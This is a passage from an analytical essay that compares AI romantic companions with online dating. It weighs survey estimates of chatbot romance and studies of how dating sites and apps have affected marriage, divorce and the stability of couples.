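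Far fewer people use chatbots for company. In the survey, 8% of chatbot users, or 4% of all adults, said they ever used one "for companionship". Men and women were equally likely to say so. A larger group, 10% of adults and 20% of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. "Companionship" covers friendship as well as romance, so the romantic share is presumably below 4%. The Pew survey is the most trustworthy one available because Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random and has no stake in the answer.

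A second independent survey gives a similar result when its count is narrowed to people who use AI for companionship or romance. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a YouGov poll for Elon University in May 2026, calls 27% of adult internet users "AI companion users", a very broad category that includes anyone who has used a chatbot in the past six months "to amuse or entertain themselves". The pollsters questioned 1,000 of these people in detail. About 20% had turned to AI for companionship when lonely, and 9% had used it "for romantic chat". That is about 5% and 2.4% of all adult internet users.

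Other surveys have produced much larger numbers. Match asked about AI companions in its 2025 survey, which it funded and ran with researchers from the Kinsey Institute, a centre for research on sex and relationships. The Institute for Family Studies and Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, which both promote marriage, have published two surveys between them. *Counterfeit Connections* (Institute for Family Studies) covers adults of all ages, and *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) covers young people who already had a human partner. The polling firm Verasight asked about apps in *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026). The highest figure for relationships comes from *Artificial Romance*, by Vantage Point, a counselling firm in Dallas.

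| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | Adult internet users | Romantic chat in the past six months | about 2.4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Uses chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Willoughby and colleagues, 2026 | 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 with a partner | "Often" chats with a romantic AI companion | 15% |
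| Singles in America, 2025 | 5,001 single adults | Has "interacted with AI as a romantic companion" | 16% |
| Institute for Family Studies, 2025 | Nearly 3,000 adults | Has ever chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner | 19% |
| Vantage Point | Adults | Claims at least one intimate or romantic relationship with an AI | 28% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | 1,000 adults | Has ever used an AI companion app | 35% |

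Survey estimates of how many people have chatbot romances differ in large part because the surveys ask different questions of different groups. More people have tried a chatbot romance than have one now, and single people and young people are more likely to try one than married people in their sixties.

Match's 16% is hard to interpret because accounts of the question differ. Axios' *D.C. singles are embracing AI for romantic partners* (2025) reports that Match counted both people who chatted with a bot for romantic or emotional intimacy and people who had AI help them write a dating profile or messages. A radio station's summary, Alice 96.5's *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?*, describes a narrower question about the companionship or emotional support that a romantic partner would normally give. In the same survey, 11% had used AI for their profiles, so if Axios is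 right, most of the 16% could be people who wanted help with a profile rather than intimacy.

The 19% from the Institute for Family Studies is probably a little high for another reason. The researchers deliberately added 1,000 people aged 18 to 30, and 31% of young men and 23% of young women had tried a romantic chatbot, compared with 15% of older men and 10% of older women. Young adults are about a fifth of the adult population, which would put the national share nearer 16%.

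Several of these surveys also rely on people who volunteer for online panels, which can make rare behavior look more common than it is. If 2% of people really have an AI partner, and one respondent in 20 clicks answers at random to finish sooner, half of the random clickers will claim an AI partner and the survey will report 4.4%. Willoughby and colleagues included trick questions, which should have caught some of these respondents. Vantage Point used the do-it-yourself service SurveyMonkey, and Gizmodo advised its readers to treat the result as an informal poll.

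Together, the better surveys suggest that perhaps 2% to 4% of American adults currently use a chatbot as a romantic partner, and that several times as many have tried it. The share is higher among young adults. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey of 2,500 people aged 18 to 28, 10% of whom had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

### Approval, disapproval and cheating

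In a Verasight poll of 1,000 American adults (*Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner*, 2026), 92% said they were unlikely to consider an AI partner, and nearly all of those chose "not likely at all". But people can decline to do something without disapproving of it. In 2005, 89% of internet users had never used a dating site, yet 44% called online dating a good way to meet people.

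How people judge somebody else's AI companion is a better measure of stigma. Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* reports a spring 2026 survey of about 1,000 single Americans aged 18 to 39, in which two in five said they would refuse to date someone who used a companion app. Among women aged 18 to 24, 51% said so. Match Group, like McLeod, benefits if AI partners seem shameful, and its commentary is sometimes slanted toward that view. For example, it says people who try companion apps are "rarely" after connection, although 38% of the youngest users in its survey gave building genuine connection as a reason.

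An independent poll is consistent with Match Group's main finding. Talker Research, a commercial pollster, surveyed 2,000 Americans in July 2026, and 36% of those in Gen Z said that getting romantic with AI would be a dealbreaker in a relationship. Match Group asked about a stranger's habit and Talker Research about a partner's behaviour, but in both cases more than a third of young people objected.

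Willoughby and colleagues found far more tolerance. In their sample, 37% thought it acceptable to use a romantic AI companion while married, and another 32% were neutral. This is hard to reconcile with Match Group's survey, in which negative views of dating an AI outnumbered positive ones by about four to one. The most likely reason is that Willoughby and colleagues' sample was unusual. About half had at least tried a romantic chatbot, and nearly a third described themselves as gay, lesbian or bisexual, a larger share than most national surveys of young adults find.

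Even in that tolerant group, 30% of regular users said their human partner knew nothing about their use. Among those concealing at least some of it, 69% said it was important that their partner not learn the full extent. When early Match.com couples lied about how they had met, both partners knew the truth. A man who hides a chatbot girlfriend from his wife may be embarrassed by the technology, or he may be hiding it for the same reason he would hide an affair.

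In Match's 2025 survey, 40% of singles agreed that having an AI boyfriend or girlfriend is cheating. About a third of Willoughby and colleagues' respondents said the same of using an AI companion, while four in ten disagreed. In the Talker Research poll, only 24% said that flirting with AI, a milder act, is cheating. These percentages can't show whether people are becoming more or less accepting, because each survey covered a different group and a different behavior.

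AI companions raise the problem of infidelity differently from online dating. A single woman who joins Match.com betrays nobody, and she can close her account once she finds a partner. An AI companion can continue alongside a marriage, so people might come to accept one for a lonely widower but still object to one for a husband, a difference that a single measure of acceptance would miss.

The age group that uses AI companions most may not approve of them most, although supporters of new technologies usually expect the young to accept a technology first and older people to follow. Adults under 30 are the heaviest users of chatbots, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of them expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% to 39% of older groups. Those views of AI in general may not carry over to companions, but Talker Research also found younger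 people more inclined to call flirting with AI cheating. With online dating, by contrast, users thought better of it than non-users did.

In Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions*, the writer Bridget Todd describes the popular image of "the lonely, pathetic schlub with an AI girlfriend", which is close to what people meant in 2005 when they called online daters desperate. Todd thinks the mockery distracts attention from the companies that design companions to encourage dependence. A pollster could easily measure this stereotype by replacing "online dating sites" with "AI companions" in Pew's old statement, but none of these surveys did.

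### Why there is no trend yet

Kuyda says that attitudes to AI friends have already begun to change. She may be right, but these surveys don't repeat any question about romantic AI companions in a form that would show a change. Pew has asked its companionship question only once, and Match first asked about AI companions in 2025. YouGov (2025) asked 5,484 adults whether they "could ever have a romantic relationship with an AI chatbot companion". Seven months later, Verasight asked how likely people were to "consider" one, so a difference between the two results could come entirely from the wording.

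The two Wheatley Institute surveys can't show whether use of simulated partners rose or fell, because they measured different things in different groups. In 2025, about a quarter of young adults had ever chatted with a simulated partner. In 2026, 15% of young adults with a human partner did so often. Match publicised a 333% increase in one year, based on asking the same question twice, but that figure concerns single people who use AI to help them date other humans.

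There is no trend to compare, and a direct comparison between AI companions and online dating depends almost entirely on which numbers are used. Take 1,000 American adults, about 750 of whom have a partner. *Finding love, sex and harassment on dating apps* (Kelly, 2023) reports from Pew's 2022 survey that one in ten partnered adults met through online dating, which is about 75 of the 1,000. On the Institute for Family Studies' figure, 190 of the 1,000 have chatted with a simulated romantic partner. A chart of these two numbers would make AI companions appear two and a half times as popular as online dating, after far fewer years, even though the 75 includes only people who found a partner and the 190 includes anyone who has chatted with a simulated one.

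But the 190 include people who tried a chatbot girlfriend briefly out of curiosity, while the 75 exclude people who spent years on dating sites without finding a partner. If 30% of adults have tried online dating, close to the share Kelly gives for singles, then 300 of the 1,000 have tried it, well above the 190 who have tried companions. Only about 24 have used a chatbot for romantic chat in the past six months, a third of the 75, and doing that is much less demanding than forming a lasting relationship.

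The two measures also change in different ways. The share of people who had ever tried an AI companion would stay at 19% even if everyone deleted theirs tomorrow. The share of couples who met online rises slowly because people who married in 1985 stay in the total until they die. This second measure also excludes relationships with chatbots, so an AI companion would count only if it led its user to another person.

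The fairest comparison is between the shares of people who have ever tried each technology. In 2005, about ten years after the first big dating sites opened, 11% of internet users had used one. By 2025, about 16% of adults had tried a romantic chatbot. The higher figure isn't surprising, since trying a chatbot is free and takes a minute, whereas many dating sites charged a fee and required a long profile. It also may not predict much about acceptance. The share of internet users who had ever used a dating site was still 11% in 2013, even though approval of online dating had risen by 15 points since 2005.

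## Did online dating change how many people marry and divorce?

The critics of the 2010s expected dating apps to reduce the number of marriages, and others had feared since the 1990s that the internet would break up existing ones. Comparing couples who met online with couples who met in bars can't settle either question, because it leaves out people who never found a partner and doesn't measure the effect dating sites could have on marriages between people who met offline.

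Most of the decline in the US marriage rate came before dating apps. According to Fortune (2024), the rate peaked at 16.4 marriages per 1,000 people in 1946 and was still above 10 in the early 1980s. By 2000, when meeting online was still unusual, it was 8.2.

The table shows what happened next. The first two columns of figures are official data from the CDC, the federal public health agency, taken partly from its *Provisional number of marriages and marriage rate*. NCFMR (2025), a family research centre at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, calculates the last column from a large Census Bureau survey.

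| Year | Marriages registered | Marriages per 1,000 people | People marrying per 1,000 unmarried people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,315,117 | 8.2 | – |
| 2008 | 2,157,397 | 7.1 | 37.5 |
| 2011 | 2,117,525 | 6.8 | 33.1 |
| 2017 | 2,236,496 | 6.9 | 33.9 |
| 2020 | 1,676,911 | – | 29.3 |
| 2022 | 2,065,905 | 6.2 | 33.3 |
| 2023 | 2,041,926 | – | 33.6 |
| 2024 | – | – | 32.9 |

The last column is the most useful because its rate covers only people who are free to marry. That rate fell by 12% between 2008 and 2024, but nearly all of the fall had happened by 2011, the year before Tinder launched. Over the next six years, as apps spread and more couples met online, single people kept marrying at about the same rate.

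The sources disagree about whether marriages rose or fell between 2017 and 2023. Registered marriages fell by about 9%, while the number of people who told the Census Bureau that they had married in the past year rose by 3%. NCFMR's *Fast Facts on American Marriages* gives 2.42 marriages for every divorce in 2024, the same ratio as in 2000, so divorces must have fallen by about the same proportion as marriages over that period.

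None of this shows the effect of online dating, because marriage might have declined more, or less, without it. To estimate that effect, economists have compared places where the internet or online dating spread at different speeds.

### Broadband and early marriage

Bellou (2013), in *The Impact of Internet Diffusion on Marriage Rates*, compared marriage across American states as home broadband spread. Broadband grew from about one line per 100 people in 2000 to 14 in 2005, much faster in some states than in others. Bellou used surveys of about 180,000 white Americans aged 21 to 30, some from before home broadband existed (1990 to 1995) and some from after (2001 to 2006), to see whether each person had ever married. She controlled for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and local conditions such as wages and the ratio of men to women. Each extra line per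 100 people was associated with a 0.53 percentage point increase in the share who had ever married.

Some other factor might have raised both broadband use and marriage in the same states, so Bellou made another estimate using telephone data. States where more homes had a telephone in 1955 also took up broadband faster half a century later. When she used only the differences in broadband that the 1955 telephone figures predict, the estimated effect more than doubled, to 1.2 points per line.

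Over 14 lines, those estimates come to about 7 and 17 percentage points. Bellou divides them by the 55% of this age group who had ever married in 1990, and concludes that broadband left marriage rates roughly 13% to 30% higher than they would otherwise have been. But the increases should be measured against the share who would have married by 2006 without broadband. The actual share in 2006 was 41%, so without broadband it would have been 34% on the low estimate and 24% on the high one, which makes the increases 22% and 69%. The high estimate is very hard to believe, because the share fell from 73% in 1974 to 55% in 1990 and, without broadband, would have had to fall to 24% over the next 16 years.

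The low estimate is also implausible, at least for teenagers. Bellou finds that each broadband line raised the share of 16- to 20-year-olds who had ever married by 0.55 percentage points, or 7.7 points over 14 lines. Only 6.5% of that age group had ever married in 1990, and teenage marriage had not become more common since then, so the estimate implies that the share would have been below zero without broadband.

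Bellou checked whether states that later got broadband quickly were already diverging from the others in the early 1990s, and found no sign of it. But the check was imprecise. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone could move the result, was 0.53 points, the same size as the effect she was trying to confirm, so she could easily have missed an earlier divergence that large.

Even a perfect estimate of broadband's effect would not measure the effect of online dating. In 2005, only about 15% of white internet users in their twenties used a dating service. In a survey Bellou cites of couples who met online, about half had met on a dating site, and the rest had met through chat rooms, instant messages, social networks and other means. People also used broadband to find jobs, which may make it easier to marry, and to keep in touch with partners who lived far away. Dating sites also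 worked over dial-up, which doesn't count as broadband.

Bellou tried to measure online dating directly, using Pew surveys to estimate the share of people in each state who had used a dating site. A rise of one percentage point in use went with a rise of 7.8 points in the share of people in their twenties who had ever married. An effect that large isn't plausible, because almost all the new users would have to be young and almost all of them would have to marry. Each survey covered only about 3,000 people, or an average of about 60 per state, so the state figures were very rough.

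Broadband may also have changed when people married more than whether they did. Bellou found no clear effect among people aged 31 to 35, most of whom had already married at least once. If online dating helped people marry at 27 instead of 31, the share of people in their twenties who were married would rise, but the share at 35 would stay the same. That would fit evidence that couples who met on dating sites marry sooner than other couples.

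Bellou's study is some evidence against the fear that the early internet discouraged young people from marrying, but it is much weaker evidence that dating sites led to marriages that would not otherwise have happened.

### County records and the neighbours' apps

Ershov and colleagues measured the use of online dating directly. For the dating-site era, 2002 to 2013, they used the browsing records of 45,000 to 100,000 households a year. For the app era, 2017 to 2023, they used records from people who were paid to share what they did on their phones, leaving out 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. They calculated how often the average person in each county used a dating service and compared that with the marriages and divorces registered there the following year.

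Comparing marriage rates in counties with more and less online dating would be misleading, because other factors can affect both. A county with many single people probably has heavy use of dating apps and few marriages, even if the apps have no effect on marriage. If a factory closes, people may have more time for dating sites and less money for weddings. Ershov and colleagues therefore needed what economists call an instrumental variable, something that changed how much people in a county dated online but had no other connection with how many of them married.

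The researchers used online dating in other counties, between 20 and 100 km away. If Tinder becomes popular in a town 50 km from yours, you are more likely to join because you have more profiles to look at, since apps like Tinder can show people up to 160 km away. You join because of what happened in the other town, not because marriage was becoming less popular in yours. If marriages in your county then fall, the app is a likely cause. The size of the effect is the change in marriages divided by the change in use. If growth nearby raises use in your county by 10% and lowers marriages there by 4%, each 1% of extra use has cut marriages by 0.4%.

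Here are the results for a 1% increase in use:

| | Marriages the next year | Divorces the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Dating sites, 2002–2013 | no clear change | up 0.50% |
| Dating apps, 2017–2023 | down 0.40% | down 0.33% |

The increase in divorce came from people over 35. When they used dating sites 1% more, divorces rose by 0.47%. The same increase among people under 35 had no clear effect on divorces and raised marriages by 0.23%, which agrees with Bellou's finding about people in their twenties. Casual sites, rather than sites for people who wanted a serious relationship, accounted for the extra divorces.

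The sites might have increased divorces by producing bad marriages or by showing unhappily married people that they had alternatives. Ershov and colleagues can't tell which from county totals, but the timing points to the second explanation. Divorces rose within a year of the extra use, and couples typically take one to two years between meeting and marrying, so few marriages that began on the sites could have ended that quickly. If the second explanation is right, the sites did break up some marriages, as early critics feared, though nobody knows how many of those marriages were worth saving.

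Marriages fell by 0.28% for each 1% increase in app use, whether the users were younger or older. Results were no better for apps marketed for serious relationships than for casual ones. The exception was apps for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people, where a 1% increase in use raised marriages by 0.009%. That figure is small partly because it is a share of all marriages in the county, few of which are between same-sex couples.

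Ershov and colleagues suggest that divorces fell in the app era because fewer people were getting married. That can explain a decline over a decade, but it should explain little of a decline within a single year, because the median time from a first marriage to separation is about seven years, according to Bellou. Ershov and colleagues also suggest that the apps produced better-suited couples, but most of those couples would have married too recently to affect the total much.

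### How far to trust the county results

The method depends on dating in one county having no connection with marriage in a county 20 to 100 km away except through online dating. This is a strong assumption for marriage, because counties that close share employers, house prices, churches and phone networks. If house prices rise across a region, people in all its counties may put off weddings and spend more evenings on their phones, and the method would wrongly attribute the fall in weddings to the apps. Ershov and colleagues cite research showing that outbreaks of sexually transmitted disease rarely spread further than 10 km in the short term, but this supports the assumption only for their results on disease, not for those on marriage.

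They tested the method by replacing the neighbouring counties with random ones from across the country, and the effects disappeared. That rules out some statistical accidents, but random counties don't share a regional economy, so effects that came from house prices would also have disappeared. They also tried counties further away, up to 200 km, and got estimates in the same direction. The neighbours' figures predicted local dating better at those distances. If people were joining because of users nearby, the figures should have predicted it less well, although the wider areas include more counties, which makes any pattern easier to detect.

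Online dating use in one county was also weakly related to use in neighbouring counties. In the app era, 1% more use in a neighbouring county was associated with only about 0.01% more use locally. Because the method divides by this small number, a slight error in the data becomes a large error in the estimate. Economists usually want the F-statistic, which measures the instrument's strength, to be at least 10. It is between 2.2 and 3.1 in the main results for marriage and divorce, and often lower in the breakdowns by age and type of app. Ershov and colleagues tell readers to keep this weakness in mind.

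The use of dating sites in neighbouring counties barely predicted their use locally. The ages and incomes of people in those counties, which Ershov and colleagues added to strengthen the method, predicted it better. The result on divorce therefore depends partly on assuming that age and income in neighbouring counties affect local divorces only through dating sites. That assumption is harder to defend than the argument about Tinder in the next town.

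In one of the study's minor results, heavier use of gay and lesbian dating sites appeared to reduce divorces between 2002 and 2013 by more than almost anything else it measured. But for most of those years same-sex couples couldn't marry in most states, so most of them had no marriages to end. Ershov and colleagues say this result is difficult to interpret, and the simplest interpretation is that their method sometimes finds effects that aren't there.

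A plain comparison over time, without the neighbouring counties as an instrument, shows no relationship between online dating and marriage or divorce in either era. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the plain comparison has the faults that the instrument was meant to fix, but it means the evidence for an effect depends entirely on the instrument. The finding that dating sites left marriages unchanged is also imprecise, since the margin of error allows a rise or fall of about 0.15% for each 1% of use.

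### Why easier searching could mean fewer couples

Ershov and colleagues use a model of the dating market to explain how a service for finding partners could reduce the number of people who marry. In the model, a user looks at one profile at a time, and each look takes some effort. If two people like each other, they match, and only then find out how well they get on. The user can then stop searching or continue.

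Suppose possible partners are spread evenly from 0 to 100 by how well they suit you, and looking at one more person takes effort equivalent to 8 points. If you have found someone who scores 60, the next person has a 40% chance of being better, by 20 points on average. The expected gain is 8 points, which only matches the effort, so you would accept anyone above 60. Now suppose an app cuts the effort to 2 points. You would then hold out for 80, because a 20% chance of gaining 10 points is worth 2. The share of people you accept falls from two in five to one in five. The people you like have also become choosier, so the chance that any one profile leads to a match falls even further.

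A bigger pool also reduces the chance of a match. Each user has more people to choose from but more rivals, so any particular woman is less likely to come across a given man's profile.

In the model, poor information has the opposite effect. When a profile reveals very little, users like more people because any of them might turn out to be wonderful. On its own, this would produce more matches, though more of them would be disappointing. Ershov and colleagues argue that with apps, easy searching and the large number of users outweighed this effect, and that many of the matches people did make were too poor to end in marriage.

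The model predicts fewer matches per profile, but that doesn't necessarily mean fewer marriages, because people on apps look at far more profiles. In the invented example, you would need to see five people on average to find one you wanted, up from two or three. If swiping lets you look at people four times as fast, you will still find someone sooner than before. Ershov and colleagues quote a figure from Hinge that one swipe in 500 led to an exchange of phone numbers. At that rate, a person who swipes 100 times a day would get a number every five days.

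Ershov and colleagues accept that the model could predict either more or fewer marriages, depending on which force is strongest. The model therefore shows that their results are possible, but it would have fitted the opposite results nearly as well.

By contrast, IBJ, a Japanese marriage agency that accounted for about 3.3% of the country's marriages in 2024, checks its members' details, charges enough to deter people who aren't serious, and records engagements. Otani (2025) found in *Nonparametric Estimation of Matching Efficiency and Elasticity in a Marriage Agency Platform* that IBJ became about three times as efficient at turning members into engaged couples between 2014 and 2025. Its members had all decided to marry before they joined, so Tinder shouldn't be expected to do as well by adopting IBJ's procedures. But the result shows that looking for a partner on a digital service need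 not lead to endless searching.

### Scaling up the estimate

The estimate is that marriages fall by 0.40% for each 1% rise in online dating use. If use doubles, this implies that marriages fall by about 24% (2^−0.40 ≈ 0.76). Starting from the 2.24 million marriages of 2017, the country would have about 540,000 fewer a year. Registered marriages fell by that much in 2020, when the pandemic stopped people from holding weddings.

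Apps had no similar effect. Registered marriages were 9% lower in 2023 than in 2017, and by the estimate, a 26% increase in app use would explain the whole decline, leaving no role for the pandemic, housing costs or anything else. If app use had doubled, something else would have had to raise marriages by about 20% at the same time to produce these totals. The legalisation of same-sex marriage added far fewer than that. NCFMR counts nearly 850,000 married same-sex couples in 2024, which is roughly 2% of all weddings in the twenty years since Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage.

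The study's records of app use make the problem worse. In one set of phone data, average use per person in a county nearly tripled between 2017 and 2018, which implies a third fewer marriages a year later. Registered marriages fell by only 5.5%, and part of that fall may not be real, since Texas's official count is lower for 2019 than for 2020, a pandemic year. In the other set, use fell by about a third between 2019 and 2023, which should have produced about 17% more marriages. *Marriages in the U.S. in 2022 Returned to Pre-Pandemic Levels* (Tsai, 2024) reported a recovery but no such increase.

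The divorce estimate fails in the same way. In the household records, use of dating sites grew almost tenfold between 2002 and 2013. If each 1% increase in use raised divorces by 0.50%, divorces should have tripled, but the typical county's divorce rate drifted down.

This means that nobody should scale the estimate up to claim that apps prevent half a million American marriages a year, but it doesn't prove that the county results are wrong. Ershov and colleagues compare counties with each other after removing whatever changed everywhere in a given year, so they don't claim to explain the national trend. An effect that holds for small differences between counties may not hold when use doubles, because the keenest users may open an app twice as often without changing their prospects. Some couples may also have delayed their weddings by a year or two, or held them in another county. At most,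 the study is weak evidence that apps have slightly reduced marriage.

Other recent studies of cause and effect don't add much on this point. Büyükeren and colleagues found that Tinder had little effect on whether students formed long-term relationships. In *The rise of online dating and heterogamous marriages*, Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2025) studied who marries whom and found that dating platforms changed the rate of interracial marriage, though the effect differed by platform. The 2026 version of their paper uses sudden jumps in a platform's local popularity, which they attribute mostly to launch advertising. Advertising is probably less closely related to house prices than the habits of neighbouring counties are, so it would be useful to apply the same method to the number of marriages.

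### Other reasons for the decline

Many couples now live together without marrying, or marry later. *Can looser ties sustain marriage?* (2026), an economic study of Dutch couples, cites a fall of more than 30% in marriage rates in the United States and Western Europe over thirty years, along with a rise in cohabitation. It suggests that the expense of divorce may deter some people from marrying. Bankey (2025), in *First Marriage Rate, 2023*, describes marriage in America as a "capstone", something people do once the rest of their adult lives are in order. Marriage rates can fall for these reasons even if people have no trouble finding partners. If apps reduced marriage because more couples lived together without marrying, Ershov and colleagues would record a loss, even though the couples might not consider it one.

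A rise in the number of people with no partner would be more worrying, and there is some evidence of one. Follett reports that fewer people are forming couples in many countries, although the timing varies and good comparable figures are scarce. Rosenfeld attributes most of the recent American rise in single adults to the pandemic. But part of the change is much older than apps. Follett points out that American teenagers began to date less in the early 1990s, before dating sites existed.

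Work is another common explanation for the decline in marriage, since men without steady jobs are less likely to marry. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *Disengaged*, think the decline in marriage has also made men less likely to work. The share of young American men without degrees who had a job or were looking for one fell by 3.2 percentage points after the mid-2000s, but it hardly changed among single men. Married men are eight to eleven points more likely to be in the labour force, and the share of these young men who were married fell by about ten points. That fall alone would account for roughly one point of the 3.2.

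Hudson and Moscoso Boedo link the fall in marriage to fast mobile internet. They compared areas that got 4G early with areas that got it late. According to the Institute for Family Studies' summary of the results, men without degrees married less, or later, where 4G arrived sooner, while men with degrees were not affected. Bellou found the opposite for broadband a decade earlier. Both could be right, because people did different things online in 2015 than in 2003.

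Dating apps don't explain the difference well. Graduates were at least as familiar with online dating as other people, so if apps kept young men from marrying, they should have affected graduates too. The Institute for Family Studies adds that marriage was declining long before smartphones, so phones can't be the whole explanation.

Smartphones may have been keeping people apart before most of them had a dating app. Until 2011 only AT&T customers could use an iPhone in the United States, so people in places with poor AT&T coverage had less reason to buy one. Myers and Hooper (2026), in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, used this difference to estimate that the spread of the iPhone explains between 33% and 52% of the decline in the American birth rate. Coverage by AT&T's rivals made no difference, which is what we would expect if the iPhone was the cause. They also found signs that people with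 iPhones spent less time together in person and had less sex. The comparison rests on the years from 2007 to 2011, before Tinder existed. However, they studied births, not marriages, and a third to a half of the decline is a lot to attribute to one phone.

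## Are couples who met online less happy or less stable?

If the critics were right about choice overload, couples who met online should be less happy and break up sooner. Early surveys did not find this. Some later ones found couples who met online slightly less satisfied than other couples, but the differences are so small that they could depend on who answered the surveys.

### The eHarmony study

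Much of the early optimism about these couples came from *Marital satisfaction and break-ups differ across on-line and off-line meeting venues* (Cacioppo et al., 2013), a survey of 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. More than a third had met their spouse online. By the time of the survey, 5.96% of the marriages that began online had broken up, compared with 7.67% of the others. People who had met online also rated their marriages slightly higher on questions about happiness, affection, communication and love, with an average score of 5.64 out of 7 compared with 5.48.

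About 45% of these online couples had met on a dating site, according to the University of Chicago's *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages*. The rest had met elsewhere online, including through social networks, chat rooms and games. Scientific American's *Meeting Your Spouse Online May Lead to A Better Marriage* reports that people who met in chat rooms and virtual worlds were less satisfied than those who met on dating sites or social networks. Among couples who met offline, those who met at school, at a place of worship or at a social gathering were happier than those who met at work, in a bar or on a blind date.

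eHarmony paid for the survey. John Cacioppo, the psychologist who led the study, was a paid adviser to the company, and one of his co-authors had directed its research laboratory. Cacioppo did insist on safeguards. eHarmony agreed in advance that the researchers would publish whatever they found and make the data public, and two independent statisticians from Harvard checked the analysis. Knight Science Journalism (2013) was still suspicious, noting how rarely a company-funded study finds that online daters are miserable. But Giles Hooker, a Cornell statistician who criticised other parts of the study, didn't think anyone would seriously question its integrity.

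Hooker's main objection was that the effects were tiny. In a sample of 19,000 people, almost any difference will be statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance alone, even if it makes little practical difference. He called the gap in satisfaction "pretty small cheese" and put the difference in break-ups at about one per 100 marriages. The published difference is 1.7 per 100, which is still small.

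Hooker was also concerned about who had answered the survey. The Washington Post reported that nearly half a million people received the questionnaire by email and nearly 200,000 replied. In Sense About Science USA's *Online Dating and the Statistical Dark Arts*, Hooker adds that about 60,000 of them were eligible, but two thirds of those gave up before the end. He suggests that people who persist with a long online survey may also persist with online dating, and so find better partners than most users do. Nobody can check this, and Hooker doubted that a better survey would have shown online dating to be much worse. But even a small bias of this kind could produce a gap of 1.7 marriages in 100.

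The University of Chicago wrote in its headline that meeting online "leads to" better marriages, a stronger claim than Cacioppo made. The differences remained after his team allowed for age, income and other background factors, but he acknowledged that people who met online might have different personalities or be keener on a lasting marriage. The survey could not remove this selection effect.

### Following the same couples for six years

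Rosenfeld had a smaller but better sample. The survey company recruited HCMST's respondents by dialling random telephone numbers and gave internet access to people who had none. Cacioppo's team relied on internet users who had volunteered for a panel. HCMST began in 2009 with 3,009 adults who had partners, with follow-ups in 2010, 2011, 2013 and 2015. Rosenfeld could therefore track which couples broke up instead of asking people about marriages that had already ended.

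At first sight, couples who met online seem less stable. They broke up at a rate of 9.5% a year, compared with 3.9% for couples who met offline. Rosenfeld expresses this difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance gives odds of 0.25 (0.20 ÷ 0.80). An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference and a ratio of 2 means the first group's odds are twice as high.

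Rosenfeld calculated the odds of a breakup month by month. Dividing the yearly rates by 12 gives monthly chances of about 0.79% for couples who met online and 0.33% for those who met offline, and the odds ratio comes to 2.46. For events this rare, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the two rates, so couples who met online were about two and a half times as likely to break up in any given month.

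But the couples who met online had also been together for much less time, an average of 4.4 years in 2009, compared with 19.1 years for the others, many of whom had married before the web existed. New couples break up far more often than long-established ones. In earlier work, Rosenfeld found that unmarried couples who had been together for less than a year broke up at a rate of more than 60% a year.

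The age of a relationship alone can produce the whole difference. Suppose that 10% of new couples and 2% of long-established couples break up each year, wherever they met. If 90% of the online couples are new, 9.2% of them will break up in a year. If 25% of the offline couples are new, 4% of them will. These invented figures give an odds ratio of about 2.4, close to the real one, even though they assume that meeting online has no effect.

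To deal with this, Rosenfeld split each couple's history into months and used a regression to estimate the chance of a break-up in each month. The regression accounted for how long the couple had been together, whether they were married, whether they were of the same sex, and the respondent's age and education. In effect, he compared a couple in their third year who had met online with a similar couple in their third year who had met at work. He then repeated the analysis using only the 1,341 couples who had met in 1995 or later, when meeting online was at least possible.

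| Couples compared | Odds ratio before adjustment | Odds ratio after adjustment | 95% confidence interval after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All couples | 2.46 | 1.10 | 0.77 to 1.59 |
| Couples who met in 1995 or later | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.66 to 1.39 |

Couples who met offline broke up at a rate of 7.3% a year. An odds ratio of 0.96 means that otherwise similar couples who met online would break up at a rate of 7.0% a year. That difference could easily be due to chance.

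The estimate is not very precise, though. The confidence interval, the range of true values that would fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 4.8% to about 10.1% of online couples breaking up each year. Rosenfeld calculates that if the true odds ratio were 1.5, which means roughly 11% of online couples breaking up each year, his data would have had an 80% chance of revealing a difference. If the ratio were 2, they would almost certainly have revealed one. He could have missed a smaller harm, or a benefit as small as the one Cacioppo and colleagues reported. Their percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.76, well inside Rosenfeld's interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

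Adjusting for marriage may also have hidden a small benefit. If meeting online leads couples to marry sooner, and marriage makes them less likely to break up, comparing married couples only with other married couples leaves that benefit out.

People also dropped out of the survey, and by 2015 only 46% of those eligible replied. This would bias the results if people stopped answering because their relationships had ended. But most of those who stopped had left the survey company's panel altogether, and giving more weight to the remaining respondents who resembled them barely changed the results.

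In the last two rounds, people whose relationships had ended explained why in their own words. Of 136 explanations, 28 mentioned infidelity, and only six (4% of the break-ups) blamed the internet for it. Divorce lawyers had put the figure at 68% in 2002. Some people may not have known about an affair or wanted to mention it, but the lawyers' figure could be typical only if a great many affairs went unreported.

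Kuyda and others expect AI companions to follow the path of online dating, an argument that depends on the early fears about online dating having been wrong. Rosenfeld's study is good evidence that, at least for dating sites, meeting online did not make couples dramatically less stable, as some had feared.

### The opposite result from the same survey

In 2014 Aditi Paul, then a doctoral student at Michigan State University, used data from the How Couples Meet and Stay Together survey (HCMST) to argue that couples who met online were more likely to break up. The Huffington Post reported that, among the unmarried couples in her analysis, 32% of those who had met online broke up during the survey, compared with 23% of those who had met offline. Among married couples, the figures were 8% and 2%. She also found that only 32% of the couples who met online were married, compared with 67% of those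 who met offline.

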